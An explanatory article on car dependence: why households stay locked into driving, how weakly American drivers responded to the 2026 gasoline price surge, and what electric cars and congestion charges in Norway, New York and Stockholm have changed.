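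In 2007, Graham Currie and Zed Senbergs reported that Melbourne's low-income households with two or more cars were concentrated in the outer suburbs. Housing is cheaper there, but transit is poor, so households spend part of their housing savings on cars. In a 2017 study of Britain and Germany, Mattioli pointed out that official statistics are poorly suited to detecting the hardship that car costs can cause. European surveys of material deprivation ask whether a household can afford a car. On that question, a family that turns off its heating to keep its car counts as better off than one that sells its car to keep the heating on.

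Showing that anyone was forced to own a car is harder. Most studies combine income with the number of cars, but some poor households value a car as much as rich ones do. A car can also be a good use of scarce money. Rolf Pendall and colleagues found in 2014 that American families with housing vouchers were more likely to find and keep jobs if they had a car, though having a job also makes it easier to pay for a car. If the single mother has the car because it gets her to a better job, a frequent bus to that job would help her more than advice about the cost of driving.

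### Shifts and appointments planned around cars

Employers, schools and clinics choose times and locations that most people can manage, and in many places most people drive. According to Severen and van Benthem, about 85 percent of American workers commute by car, including carpoolers, compared with 64 percent in the United Kingdom. A warehouse manager who schedules a shift to end at 11 p.m. may never have thought about buses. The daughter's swimming practice ends after the school bus has left, presumably because the coach assumes a parent will pick her up. Many American high schools have also helped teach this expectation by offering subsidized driving lessons.

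These people only have to assume that others will drive, whether or not they think driving is good. Acting on that assumption gives people another reason to drive, which makes it safer for the next person to assume the same. A clinic that moves to a cheap site beside the highway loses few patients if nearly all of them have cars, and the patients who used to walk now have a reason to get a car.

In *Motonormativity* (2023), Walker, Tapp and Davis make the stronger claim that people excuse harms from driving that they would condemn in anything else. They call this bias motonormativity, and believe it is largely unconscious and affects officials and doctors as well as drivers.

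To test it, they had the polling company YouGov put five statements to 2,157 British adults in October 2016. About half, chosen at random, saw statements about driving, and the others saw the same statements with a word or two changed. Seventeen percent agreed that people shouldn't drive in highly populated areas where others have to breathe in the car fumes, while 75 percent agreed when the statement was about smoking and cigarette fumes.

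Three other pairs produced differences. People judged the owner of a stolen car differently from the owner of other belongings left in the street. They were more willing to accept serious injury as a natural risk of driving than of working. Responses to the idea that there is no point in expecting people to cut down also differed between driving and drinking. The fifth pair showed no difference, as hardly anyone thought it acceptable for either a delivery driver or a chef to bend safety rules to stay profitable.

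### What the smoking question measures

The two versions about fumes differ more than their wording suggests. Streetsblog SF's *The dangers of driving are way more normalized than we think* (2023) reports the objection that cigarettes benefit only smokers and tobacco companies, while driving also delivers goods that everyone uses. Walker answered that drawing attention to pro-car bias was part of the point. But someone who agrees that people shouldn't smoke in a crowded street is asking smokers to wait or go elsewhere, while someone who agrees that people shouldn't drive there might have to do without the plumber and the bus. So the 58-point gap must partly reflect reasonable judgment about what people would have to give up, though the survey can't show how much. The same is true of theft, because people can usually take a bag indoors, but many have nowhere except the street to leave a car.

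Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose questions likely to reveal a difference, but reply that a question can only reveal a bias that already exists. This would be a good answer if the two versions of each question differed only in whether they were about cars.

Other surveys have found the same basic result. In *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, Goddard (2024) repeated the experiment in the United States. Streetsblog USA's *Driving is a public health threat* (2024) reports that 94 percent agreed with the statement about fumes when it concerned smoking, and only about a fifth when it concerned driving. At least one of Goddard's charts leaves out neutral answers, so the 94 percent may not be comparable with the British 75 percent.

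Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) surveyed 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States for a follow-up study, *Why do cars get a free ride*. This time each person rated both versions of every statement on a seven-point scale. Agreement was 2.15 points higher for the statement about smoking than for the one about driving, about the same gap as in 2016 after allowing for the different scales. The gap ranged from 1.77 points in the Netherlands to 2.42 in the United States.

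The size of the gap casts doubt on the idea of an unconscious bias. People who saw both statements could have noticed and corrected the inconsistency, but they did not. They may believe that driving and smoking really are different.

The follow-up is also weaker evidence for a general bias than for the reaction to fumes. Two of its five pairs went the other way. Respondents were less fatalistic about deaths in traffic than about deaths from disease, and they preferred spending other people's taxes on cyclists to spending them on drivers. Answers to the five pairs were only weakly related, so people who excused car fumes were not much more likely to excuse anything else about cars. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether a set of questions picks up the same thing, was 0.28, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

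Walker and te Brömmelstroet also found that two-thirds of the American respondents thought they supported travel without a car more than other people in their area did, while only 8 percent thought they supported it less. Many of them must have underestimated their neighbors, unless the survey reached unusually keen supporters. That is possible because it recruited paid volunteers online, but a representative British poll had found a similar pattern for cycling. This finding may matter more for how expectations last, because if people keep quiet when they think nobody agrees with them, a town can go on planning for cars after most residents would accept something else.

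### Getting around without driving

About three in ten British adults in the 2016 survey drove less than once a month or not at all. They answered most of the questions much as drivers did. They were more likely than drivers to object to driving in crowded areas, but most still did not object. Many non-drivers also seem to think of driving as the normal way to travel.

How much people lose by not driving depends on where they live. The earlier lottery study found that San Franciscans in buildings with less parking were no less likely to have a job. In the family's subdivision, someone who couldn't drive could not get to the warehouse, and could work at the hospital only on shifts that suited the bus. She would need rides from other people for much else. People who stop driving in old age can lose much of their independence this way. A 2016 review by Stanford Chihuri and colleagues found that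 they had almost twice the risk of depressive symptoms, though poor health can make people both depressed and unable to drive.

Children are the largest group of people who can't drive, and in some countries they used to get around alone much more. *One False Move* (1990), by Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg, reported that 80 percent of English seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971, but only 9 percent did in 1990. Fewer children were dying on the roads even though traffic had increased, and the book argued that this was largely because parents no longer let them near it. A father who drives his son to school because the road is dangerous adds to the traffic that worries other parents.

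Children who always travel with an adult get less practice crossing roads and finding their way. A 2002 study in Rome by Antonella Rissotto and Francesco Tonucci found that children who walked to school alone drew better maps of the route and the neighborhood than children who went with an adult. Parents may be quicker to let a child with a good sense of direction go out alone, so practice may not explain all of the difference. But children probably can't learn to judge traffic or change buses without doing it.

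This is a form of deskilling, because a tool does the work that would have taught the skill. The family's daughter could have a driver's license before she has ever crossed the four-lane road by herself. Teenagers are also getting their licenses later. About 44 percent of American 16-year-olds had a full license in 1980, but only 28 percent did in 2010, after many states had introduced stricter licensing. In a place without good buses or safe streets, a later license mostly means another year or two of rides from a parent.

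### Social practice theory

Psychologists who study habit explain driving by looking at the driver, while social practice theory, a sociological approach, starts from the activity. In *The Dynamics of Social Practice* (2012), Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson describe a practice as a combination of materials, skills and meanings. A family's weekly shop, for example, needs a car, a large refrigerator and a supermarket with a parking lot. It also takes skill in planning a week of meals, and it fits an idea of what good parents provide. For the parents, driving is more a part of this way of shopping than a separate decision.

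Loader, drawing on the sociologist John Urry, describes the car as part of a system that includes roads, industries and filling stations. Shove argued in 2010 that policymakers who target individual attitudes and choices overlook most of this system and blame people for things they can't change alone. The parent at the warehouse could try to break her habit of driving, but her shift is an organizational routine that she can't change without the people she works with.

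The two accounts lead to different predictions when people's surroundings change but they don't move, as when the new bus starts running to the warehouse. If habit is the main obstacle, established residents should be slow to notice the bus, because they still go straight to their cars each morning. People who have just moved in should take it sooner. Free tickets should work best during a month of roadworks, and some of those who try the bus should keep using it afterward, even if nothing else in their lives has changed.

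If practices matter more, newcomers and established residents should respond in roughly the same way, because they work the same shifts and use the same supermarket. Few people would take the bus until other things changed too, such as when the late shift ends or whether the supermarket delivers. Driving could also fall without anyone trying to drive less. In 2020, for example, many office employees stopped commuting because the pandemic moved their work home. This doesn't settle the argument, though, because working from home also removed the cues for driving.

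If household commitments keep families driving, we would expect them to switch to other transport when the car loan ends or the second car breaks down, whether they arrived last month or ten years ago.

The Helsinki study gives a little evidence on this. All three explanations can explain why average driving there changed so little when transit became faster. But newcomers from places with more driving tended to keep driving more than established residents did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that moving gives people a fresh start. Even if they left their old cues behind, they may have brought their cars and their liking for driving.

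Practice theory is harder to test, because almost any result can be explained afterward by some part of the practice that did or didn't change. For a fair test, researchers would have to name that part in advance. For the warehouse bus, they could predict that few workers will ride it, even with unlimited free tickets, until the late shift ends before the last bus leaves.

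## What drivers do when fuel becomes expensive

A sudden rise in gasoline prices is one of the few chances to test for lock-in on a large scale, because prices can jump within weeks while the streets, the zoning and the invented family's two jobs stay the same.

### Skipped trips, new cars and new addresses

The short-run price elasticity of fuel use measures how people respond to a price change while they still have the same cars, homes and jobs, usually within a year. The long-run elasticity also includes how they respond once they have had time to replace those things. Both are negative, and the long-run elasticity is larger in magnitude.

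Within a week of a price rise, a family with two cars can combine errands, skip a trip, drive more slowly or use the more efficient car for the longer commute. Within a few years it can replace a car. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so the national fleet changes much more slowly. Changing the distances between homes and jobs across a metropolitan area takes decades.

In 2004, Phil Goodwin, Joyce Dargay and Mark Hanly reviewed dozens of studies of fuel prices. They concluded that if the price rises by 10 percent and stays there, traffic falls by about 1 percent within a year and about 3 percent after five years or so. Fuel use falls by about 2.5 percent within a year and more than 6 percent in the longer run. It falls about twice as much as traffic because people also buy more efficient cars and drive them more economically. Five years is too short for a suburb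 to change much, so these long-run figures mostly leave out the effect of moving homes and jobs.

In 2026 the price of gasoline in the United States rose by about 31 percent. With a price elasticity of −0.1, fuel use would fall by about 2.7 percent (1.31^(−0.1) ≈ 0.973).

| Elasticity | Change in fuel use after a 31% price rise | The family's 8 gallons a week become |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −2.7% | 7.8 |
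| −0.3 | −7.8% | 7.4 |
| −0.6 | −15% | 6.8 |

If the family keeps its cars and its way of driving, an elasticity of −0.1 means driving about 6 fewer miles a week, the distance to the supermarket and back. It could save those miles by having groceries delivered. An elasticity of −0.3 means about 17 fewer miles, almost a whole day's commute to the warehouse. The family would probably need a different car to reach −0.6.

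### What changed after the 1970s oil crises

Fuel prices jumped after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and again after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and both times many American filling stations ran out of gasoline. Americans drove about 2.5 percent less in 1974 than in 1973, but by 1975 they were driving more than before the embargo.

According to federal statistics, gasoline use fell by about 12 percent between 1978 and 1982, the period of the second oil shock, while vehicle travel rose by about 3 percent. Gasoline used per mile therefore fell by about 15 percent, mostly because cars became more efficient and partly because some trucks switched to diesel.

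High prices were only part of the reason people bought more efficient cars. As the journalist Rogelberg notes, Congress passed fuel economy standards two years after the 1973 shock. The standards required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the average before the law. Recessions, gasoline shortages and a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour also held down fuel use, so the 12 percent fall isn't a reliable measure of how much drivers respond to price.

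The savings lasted longer than the high prices. Gasoline became cheap again in the mid-1980s, but Americans' gasoline use did not return to its 1978 level until 1993. Natasha Kaneva, the head of commodities strategy at JPMorgan, says in CNN's *Did the Iran war force peak oil?* (2026) that past oil shocks often left lasting declines in gasoline demand. These declines seem to have come mostly from changes in cars, apart from a small lasting effect on people who were teenagers at the time.

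Settlement kept spreading. Through both oil crises and until about 1994, developers built streets that were less and less connected. Americans drove almost 40 percent more miles in 1990 than in 1978. The family in the fuel formula would have used fewer gallons per mile, while its miles per trip stayed the same or grew.

### Gasoline in 2026

The Iran war began on February 28, 2026. Iranian attacks deterred tankers from using the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and ships loaded with crude were stuck in the Persian Gulf for more than three months. Regular gasoline in the United States rose from $2.94 a gallon in the week before the war to $4.23 on April 29, the highest price since July 2022, according to Reuters' *Gasoline stocks plummet, prices climb with peak demand season around the corner* (2026). An analyst quoted there expected drivers to cut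 back after another month or two. The price eased in June, then rose to a peak of $4.48 on September 21, according to federal data cited in MundoNow's *Gas Prices See Largest Weekly Drop Since June* (2026).

In *Is the U.S. Using Less Gasoline and Diesel?*, published on November 16, the economist Lucas Davis (2026) looked for the cutback in federal consumption data and found "no discernible evidence" of one. Gasoline had cost 31 percent more since the war began than in the same months of 2025, yet Americans had used about as much of it. Consumption had been drifting down slightly before the war, so an upward trend is unlikely to have masked a large response. Diesel had cost 51 percent more, and its consumption had not visibly fallen either.

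Traffic counts mostly agree. The Federal Highway Administration's monthly estimate, *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026), put driving in March 1.6 percent above the year before. Later reports show a rise of 0.7 percent in April, a fall of 0.7 percent in May and a rise of 0.9 percent in June. The May fall was the first since February 2025, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Traffic Volume Down in May Compared to 2025* (2026).

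Those reports do show a slight sign of a response. Driving grew by about 1.4 percent in January and February, but by only 0.6 percent from March through June. If fuel prices caused this slowdown, the elasticity would be about −0.03, but winter weather alone could change the January and February figures by as much as the slowdown.

Davis used "product supplied", which counts gasoline as it leaves refineries and bulk terminals. This measure includes fuel for boats and lawn mowers, and it omits changes in the amount stored at filling stations. Stations sell what they receive fairly quickly, so those changes matter much less over eight months than over one. Comparisons over a few weeks are noisy. In the four weeks to November 20, gasoline supplied was 0.2 percent lower than a year earlier, according to OilReview's *Запаси бензину у США зросли до 217,7 млн барелів* (2026), a Ukrainian report of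 the federal figures. One week later, OilReview reported that the four-week average was 0.9 percent higher than a year earlier.

Sales records from individual stations show a larger response. *The Incidence of Fuel-Price Shocks and Tax Holidays*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper (Bradt and Taylor, 2026), compares prices and sales at about 13,200 stations through the end of June with predictions based on each station's earlier pattern. Prices averaged 30 percent above the predictions and sales about 6 percent below them, an elasticity of about −0.23. By the last month the elasticity had reached −0.36.

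A national fall of 6 percent is hard to reconcile with the traffic counts. If Americans had bought 6 percent less gasoline while driving 0.6 percent more, their cars would have had to go about 7 percent farther on each gallon within four months. Slower driving could account for some of that gain, but probably not most of it.

Some of the missing sales may have gone to supermarkets or warehouse clubs as drivers looked for lower prices. The stations in the sample are convenience stores that together sell about 6.5 percent of the country's gasoline. One driver in Reuters' *US drivers cut back as Iran war pushes fuel costs higher* (2026) was going extra miles to avoid the pumps near home. Bradt and Taylor discuss customers who switch stations. They also warn that their predictions become less reliable the further they extend past February.

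The federal data are the better guide to the country as a whole because they cover nearly all gasoline. An elasticity of −0.3 would have meant almost 8 percent less fuel use, which should have been visible over eight months. An elasticity of −0.1 would have meant a drop of 2.7 percent, which would be easier to miss, but even that elasticity looks slightly too large.

### What drivers told pollsters

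In a poll of more than 2,500 adults at the end of April, reported by Fortune (2026), 44 percent said they were driving less and 42 percent said they had cut other household spending to afford gasoline. In June, 57 percent said they were driving less, according to Gallup's *Gas Prices Hitting Americans' Finances, Travel Plans*.

The gap Davis sees between what people say and what they do may be smaller than it looks, because neither figure measures how much less people drove. If 57 percent of drivers each cut their driving by 5 percent and everyone else drove as much as before, total driving would fall by less than 3 percent. Gallup also asked whether people were driving less than they might have otherwise. Someone who had planned a 1,000-mile vacation and drove 600 miles instead could truthfully say yes, even if she had stayed home the year before.

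The polls and the consumption data still conflict if most of those people made large cuts. Some respondents may have remembered one canceled trip and forgotten extra trips they took, or used their answer to express how they felt about the price.

### What a weak response can show

The hospital commute shows why a price rise of 31 percent is a weak test of lock-in. Suppose gasoline rises from $3.50 to about $4.60 a gallon. Fuel for the 24-mile round trip then costs $4.10 instead of $3.10. The bus costs $4 and takes about an hour and a half longer each way. If the parent values that time at $10 an hour, the bus is cheaper overall only when gasoline costs more than about $38 a gallon.

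If a fast bus took only 15 minutes longer than driving each way, the parent would switch at about $10 a gallon. The family would be far less locked in, but at $4.60 the parent would still drive. At that price, national fuel use would look the same whether the country had slow buses or fast ones.

Drivers may also keep buying gasoline because it takes up little of their budget, though this does not seem to be the main reason. Lutz Kilian, an economist at the Dallas Fed, pointed out early in the war that the price was quite low after adjusting for inflation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Iran war fuels higher gas prices, leaving Americans with 'no choice'*. If a small budget share were the main reason, people in poor neighborhoods should have cut back considerably more than people in rich ones, but Bradt and Taylor found that by early summer, sales had fallen by about 14 percent in both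 the poorest and the richest fifth of neighborhoods. Both estimates may be too high, but that would not by itself hide a large difference between the two groups.

How drivers respond also depends on where they expect the price to go. A family that thinks it will drop by next year has little reason to buy a different car or move. Federal forecasters predicted in November that gasoline would average $3.73 a gallon in 2027, down from $3.89 in 2026 but well above the $3.10 of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Lifts 2027 U.S. Gasoline Forecast to $3.73 a Gallon* (2026). Anyone who believed that forecast would expect little relief from waiting, but most drivers have probably never seen it.

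The research institute Brookings blames the weak response on land use. It argues that the average American trip has been longer than 9 miles since the 1990s and that spread-out development leaves people with poor substitutes for driving. This is plausible, and if it is right, people in compact places should respond more than people in sprawling ones. But Bradt and Taylor report in a footnote that the responses were similar in more and less urban areas.

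That result counts somewhat against Brookings's explanation, but the comparison is crude. It classifies stations by where they are, though their customers may live elsewhere. Many urban neighborhoods in the United States also have poor transit. People in compact places already drive less, and if they walk to the shops, the driving they still do may be the hardest to give up.

Comparing periods gives Brookings a little more support. Jonathan Hughes, Christopher Knittel and Daniel Sperling estimated in 2008 that the short-run elasticity in the United States was −0.21 to −0.34 in the late 1970s, but only −0.03 to −0.08 from 2001 to 2006. Suburbs had spread in the meantime, which could have made driving harder to avoid. Incomes had also risen and cars had become more efficient, so each mile took a smaller share of a household's budget. Later studies with more detailed data have found larger elasticities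 for the 2000s, so part of the decline may be due to the method.

Differences between countries in 2026 are even harder to interpret. *Global oil demand is dropping, but US drivers keep buying more gas* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that world oil demand in May was 5.3 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier and China's was 9 percent lower, while Americans used more gasoline in the second quarter. But the figures for China and the world cover all oil, including fuel for planes and factories, and parts of Asia faced shortages as well as high prices. Governments also shielded drivers. *Gas Prices Will Stay Higher for Longer, Even if Oil Falls* (Hindustan Times) cites a count of 92 countries that used tax cuts, subsidies, price caps or similar support, which helped keep global gasoline demand up.

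A better comparison would use price differences that have lasted for decades. Europeans have long paid much higher fuel taxes than Americans. Thomas Sterner estimated in 2007 that Europe would have used about twice as much fuel if its fuel taxes had been as low as those in the United States. But Europe's lower fuel use may also partly explain its higher taxes, since voters who can take a train have less reason to oppose a fuel tax.

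### Who pays

When people buy nearly as much gasoline at a higher price, they have less money for other things. Americans had spent an extra $88 billion on gasoline by mid-November, according to a Brown University estimate cited in *U.S. drivers are just absorbing high gasoline prices* (Geman, 2026). Another estimate cited there puts the extra cost at $300 to $730 per household from March to August.

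Poor households spend a larger share of their income on fuel, even though rich ones buy more of it. In Bradt and Taylor's data, gasoline rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent of household income in the poorest fifth of neighborhoods and from 1.3 to 1.6 percent in the richest fifth. The increase was about 2.9 times as large in the poorest neighborhoods, and nearly all of the gap arose because people there were already spending a larger share of their income on gasoline before the war. These shares are estimates because they are calculated by dividing sales at each neighborhood's stations by its residents' income. Leaving out neighborhoods that many workers commute into made almost no difference to the gap.

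In the first four weeks, drivers in the poorest neighborhoods bought 13.6 percent less gasoline per visit to the pump but visited 7.6 percent more often. People short of cash may have been buying what they could afford that day. Among Americans earning under $50,000 a year, 28 percent told Gallup that gasoline prices were causing them severe hardship, compared with 8 percent of those earning $100,000 or more.

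The burden of expensive fuel depends on where households live as well as on their income. Bradt and Taylor estimate that households in West Virginia, Mississippi, Nevada, Wyoming and Alabama bore the heaviest burden relative to income, while the District of Columbia had the lightest. Most of the variation between states came from how much of their income households were already spending on fuel.

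In 2005 the Australian researchers Jago Dodson and Neil Sipe began publishing maps of "oil vulnerability" within cities, which combined census figures on car ownership, commuting by car and social disadvantage. A later version added mortgages, because interest rates may rise along with fuel prices. In Brisbane, Sydney and Melbourne, the most vulnerable areas were mostly in the outer suburbs, where housing is cheaper and transit is poor. Wealthier inner suburbs had low vulnerability scores.

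The maps show where a rise in fuel prices is likely to hurt, but not how much anyone ends up paying. People in two neighborhoods with the same score could drive very different distances. The researchers also chose how much weight to give each factor, and residents of an area with many mortgages and good incomes may cope better than its score suggests.

### Why fuel prices become political

Drivers who can't easily buy less gasoline can ask politicians to make it cheaper. In March 2026, Georgia suspended its fuel tax of 33 cents a gallon for 74 days. Bradt and Taylor found that pump prices fell by 64 percent of the tax cut, which offset about 28 percent of the extra cost per gallon for rich and poor neighborhoods alike. They calculate that sending the same money mainly to poorer households would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor neighborhoods. A tax holiday is quicker than such payments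 and easier to notice, since drivers see it on filling station signs. It also rewards people for driving, though Georgia's probably added little traffic because drivers respond so weakly to prices.

Governments find it hard to raise fuel taxes. In 2018, with fuel prices already rising, France planned another increase in its taxes on diesel and gasoline, partly to reduce emissions. On November 17, more than a quarter of a million people put on the yellow safety vests that French drivers must keep in their cars and blocked roads and roundabouts. Many came from small towns and the outskirts of cities, where people need a car to get to work. They had other complaints too, including a recent cut in taxes on the wealthy. In December the government canceled the increase.

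People may oppose a carbon tax even if the revenue is returned to them. Early in 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on a carbon tax that would divide its revenue equally among all adults. Most rejected it, and most overestimated how much they would lose. Many also doubted that it would reduce pollution, a reasonable doubt in a place where nobody could drive much less.

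## Which parts of car dependence have been undone, and how fast

Switching away from oil, driving less and needing a car less are separate changes, and each weakens a different kind of lock-in. For example, a driver in a small French town who opposed the fuel tax because she had to drive to work could have avoided the tax by buying an electric car. She would have stopped burning oil, but her commute would have been just as long, and she would still have needed a car to keep her job.

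| Change | Lock-in it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving oil | Infrastructural: engines, refineries, gas stations | Distances, parking and zoning rules, the cost of a car |
| Driving less | Behavioral: habits and work schedules | The layout, and usually the household's cars |
| Needing a car less | Spatial, and the rules that preserve the layout | Oil, for the trips people still drive |

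Any one of these changes can happen without the other two.

### Electric cars in three countries

Norway has come closest to ending the sale of cars that burn petrol or diesel. In November 2026, 97.7 percent of its new cars were fully electric, according to Moja Norwegia's *Norway One Step Away from Another Record* (2026). The share for the year so far was 98 percent, up from 64.5 percent in 2021. But electric cars made up only 36.1 percent of cars on the road at the end of October, according to Il Messaggero's *Norvegia, immatricolazioni elettriche record al 98,8%, quota marchi cinesi al 22,5%* (2026).

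The fleet lags behind sales because Norwegians replace few of their cars each year. They bought a record 179,550 new cars in 2025, about 6 percent of the 2.9 million on the road. Even if sales stayed at that level and every new electric car replaced one with a combustion engine, it would take more than ten years to replace the remaining combustion-engine cars.

Taxes account for much of Norway's switch to electric cars. For decades the country taxed gasoline and diesel cars heavily while exempting electric ones from most of the same taxes. Buyers watch these rules closely, registering 35,188 new cars in December 2025, just before a tax change, and 2,218 the next month.

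In China, "new energy vehicles" made up 67.5 percent of passenger cars sold to domestic buyers in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's NEV retail sales pass 1 million in October*. The category includes plug-in hybrids, which burn gasoline on some trips. The share was a record, but the market was shrinking. Sales of new energy vehicles fell 13.7 percent from a year earlier and sales of other cars fell 45 percent, according to World Journal's *中國10月乘用車零售年減27% 出口卻大增68.5%* (2026), which reports that the industry association blamed the steeper drop on high oil prices. New energy vehicles made up about 10 percent of China's fleet in mid-2025, by the Ministry of Public Security's count, and that share must have risen since.

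The United States is far behind both. Electric cars made up about 6.4 percent of new sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026). Their share had reached 11 percent a year earlier, as buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit before it expired (Bloomberg, cited in Investor.bg's *Електромобилите щурмуват отчаяно САЩ преди края на федералните стимули*). Americans bought about 726,000 electric cars in the first nine months of 2026, a quarter of one percent of the nearly 300 million cars and light trucks they own. Perhaps 2 percent of that fleet is electric.

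Price explains some of the gap between the two largest markets. The average new electric car in the United States cost $55,842 in September (UA.News, *Used EV share in the US reaches record 3.3%*, 2026). In China, the best-selling price range for new energy cars this year was roughly $15,000 to $22,000 (Global Times, *NEVs gain further ground in China's auto market*, 2026).

Electric cars would save the family some money. The parents' 216 miles a week would take about 65 kilowatt-hours. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would pay around $48 a month for electricity instead of $120 for gasoline. A used electric car costs about $2,100 more than other used cars on average, and if the family replaced only one of its cars, the savings would take about five years to cover the difference. The family would still have to pay for insurance, repairs and the loan, which make up most of the $950 a month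 it spends on its cars, and the daughter would still need as many rides.

The family would also stop paying federal fuel tax, including the $12 a year that goes to transit. In Norway, drivers of electric cars could for years park for free, pass through tolls for free and use bus lanes. The economists Bjart Holtsmark and Anders Skonhoft argued in 2014 that these privileges encouraged households to buy a second car and to drive instead of cycling or taking the bus. Public money can therefore help people stop using oil while making them more dependent on their cars.

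### Whether urban form still locks in carbon

Norway's new-car market became almost entirely electric without changes to the layout of housing or streets. This is the strongest objection to treating urban form as carbon lock-in, because if every car in a subdivision can be electric in 20 years, the layout locks in driving but not emissions.

Supporters of compact cities can answer that electric cars still cause emissions, so a compact layout still saves carbon, though about two-thirds less than with gasoline cars. The family's gasoline produces about 3.7 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Electric cars covering the same distance on average American electricity would cause about 1.3 tons. If a compact layout halved the distance, it would save about 1.9 tons a year with gasoline cars but only 0.6 with electric ones, and less as power plants get cleaner.

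These figures leave out emissions from making the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2025 that making an electric car causes about 40 percent more emissions than making a gasoline car, but that an electric car sold in Europe causes 73 percent less over its whole life. Manufacturing emissions depend more on how many cars people own than on how far they drive, so a city layout that lets a family manage with one car instead of two would avoid some of these emissions.

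Cars are replaced slowly. About 94 percent of new American cars still have combustion engines, and many of them will be on the road in the 2040s. While they are in use, the distance between home and work will help determine how much gasoline they burn. That distance changes even more slowly than the cars do, so their slow turnover is a better argument against building more spread-out suburbs today than for expecting quick savings from rebuilding old ones.

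Batteries also need lithium and other metals. Thea Riofrancos and colleagues estimated in 2023 that less car use and denser cities could cut American lithium demand in 2050 by 18 to 66 percent, compared with electrifying today's pattern of driving. They also found that smaller batteries could cut demand by 42 percent without changing how people travel. The effects of mining are a good reason to want fewer and smaller cars, but they are a separate problem from carbon.

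The objection is therefore largely right. A street plan can lock in driving for a century, but it locks in carbon emissions only for as long as cars run on fossil fuels or on electricity generated from them. That could be about two more decades in Norway, where the grid is already clean, and much longer in the United States if electric car sales stay at their current level.

### New York's congestion charge

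Since January 5, 2025, New York has charged most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street during the day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the subway, collects the toll. Its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered between January and October 2025 than would have without the toll.

To estimate how many vehicles would have entered, the MTA started with counts from October days in 2022 and 2023, about 640,000 a day, and adjusted them for weekends and the time of year. Entries were 8 to 14 percent below this baseline, depending on the month. According to slides published by the US Transportation Research Board, the MTA stopped maintaining the baseline after the first year, so it will be harder to tell whether the reduction lasts.

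Driving inside the zone fell less, by 7.1 percent. Taxi and ride-hailing trips there increased slightly, which may be part of the reason. Some drivers traveled at a different time instead of giving up the trip. The peak toll starts at 5 a.m. on weekdays, and 4 to 5 a.m. was the only hour in which more vehicles entered than before.

The effect on speed is easier to establish. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, compared Google Maps data for New York with a composite of places that had no new toll. They found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 percent. Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads leading into it, which is evidence against the fear that drivers would clog other streets instead.

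It is less clear where the missing drivers went. Subway trips into the zone rose 9 percent, but the MTA says they were already growing. Office attendance in Manhattan also rose, from 72 to 76 percent of its pre-pandemic level, according to a survey cited in Eno Center for Transportation's *Has New York’s Congestion Pricing Reduced Congestion?*. Across the region, transit ridership in the last quarter of 2025 was only 1.1 percent higher than a year earlier and still 27.1 percent below 2019, according to METRO Magazine's *Q4 Travel Data Reveals Drop in Vehicle Traffic to Manhattan Congestion Zone* (2026).

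A Cornell study found that the toll cut fine-particle pollution by 22 percent, a figure officials quoted widely, but other studies have not supported it. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), which controlled for more of the other influences, found that pollution in the zone had stayed the same or fallen slightly.

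The toll nearly didn't happen because Governor Kathy Hochul paused it in 2024. She brought it back after that year's election at $9 instead of $15. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew federal approval. Judge Lewis Liman ruled in March 2026 that the administration had no authority to do so on its own, as AP's *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026) reports. The government appealed, arguing that an agency can always reconsider what it has approved. A law professor quoted in Streetsblog New York City's *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (2026) called this a stretch, and the outlet notes that the agreement authorizing the toll has no clause for revoking it.

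The appeal was still pending at the end of November, according to Streetsblog New York City's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026), which counts nine other lawsuits the MTA has defeated. That month, the federal transportation department advertised grants for congestion pricing, then deleted the words from its website.

The toll is now creating its own lock-in. It raised more than $550 million in its first year, and the MTA is using that income to support $15 billion of elevators, signals, trains and a subway extension, according to Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing* (2026). A future governor who wanted to end the toll would have to replace the money or cancel projects that riders are waiting for. Fuel taxes reserved for roads protect road building in much the same way.

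But the zone is the easiest place in the United States to reach without a car. Most people who worked there already came by transit. A $9 toll on the road to the family's hospital would mostly take $9 a day from people who couldn't avoid it.

### Stockholm with and without the charge

Stockholm is a better test than New York because it switched its congestion charge on, off and on again. In a trial that began on January 3, 2006, drivers paid 1 to 2 euros each time they crossed a line around the inner city on a weekday. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that traffic was 28 percent lower in January, and 20 to 22 percent lower from March to June, than in the same months of 2005.

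Car commutes across the line fell by about 24 percent, and nearly all the commuters who stopped driving across it switched to transit. Shopping and leisure trips by car fell by a similar share, mostly because people went somewhere else or went less often.

The city lifted the charge at the end of July. Traffic rebounded at once, but for the next year it stayed 5 to 10 percent below its 2005 level. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic was again 21 percent below that level. If the measurements are right, between a quarter and a half of the reduction lasted without the charge. Roadworks and faulty equipment make the figures for the year without the charge less reliable than the others.

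Börjesson and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried an alternative during the trial and liked it better, as a few London commuters did during the Underground strike. Others may have made a purchase that was expensive to reverse, such as a motorcycle. But most of the lost traffic came back, so most of these drivers had probably preferred driving at the old price all along.

They responded far more strongly than American drivers did to expensive gasoline in 2026, partly because the charge raised the price of a trip by more. The median car trip across the line was 13 kilometers (about 8 miles) and cost around 1.95 euros, so a peak charge of 2 euros roughly doubled the cost. Gasoline in the United States rose by only 31 percent. Drivers could also avoid the charge by traveling at another time or shopping in the suburbs, but neither change lowers the price of gasoline.

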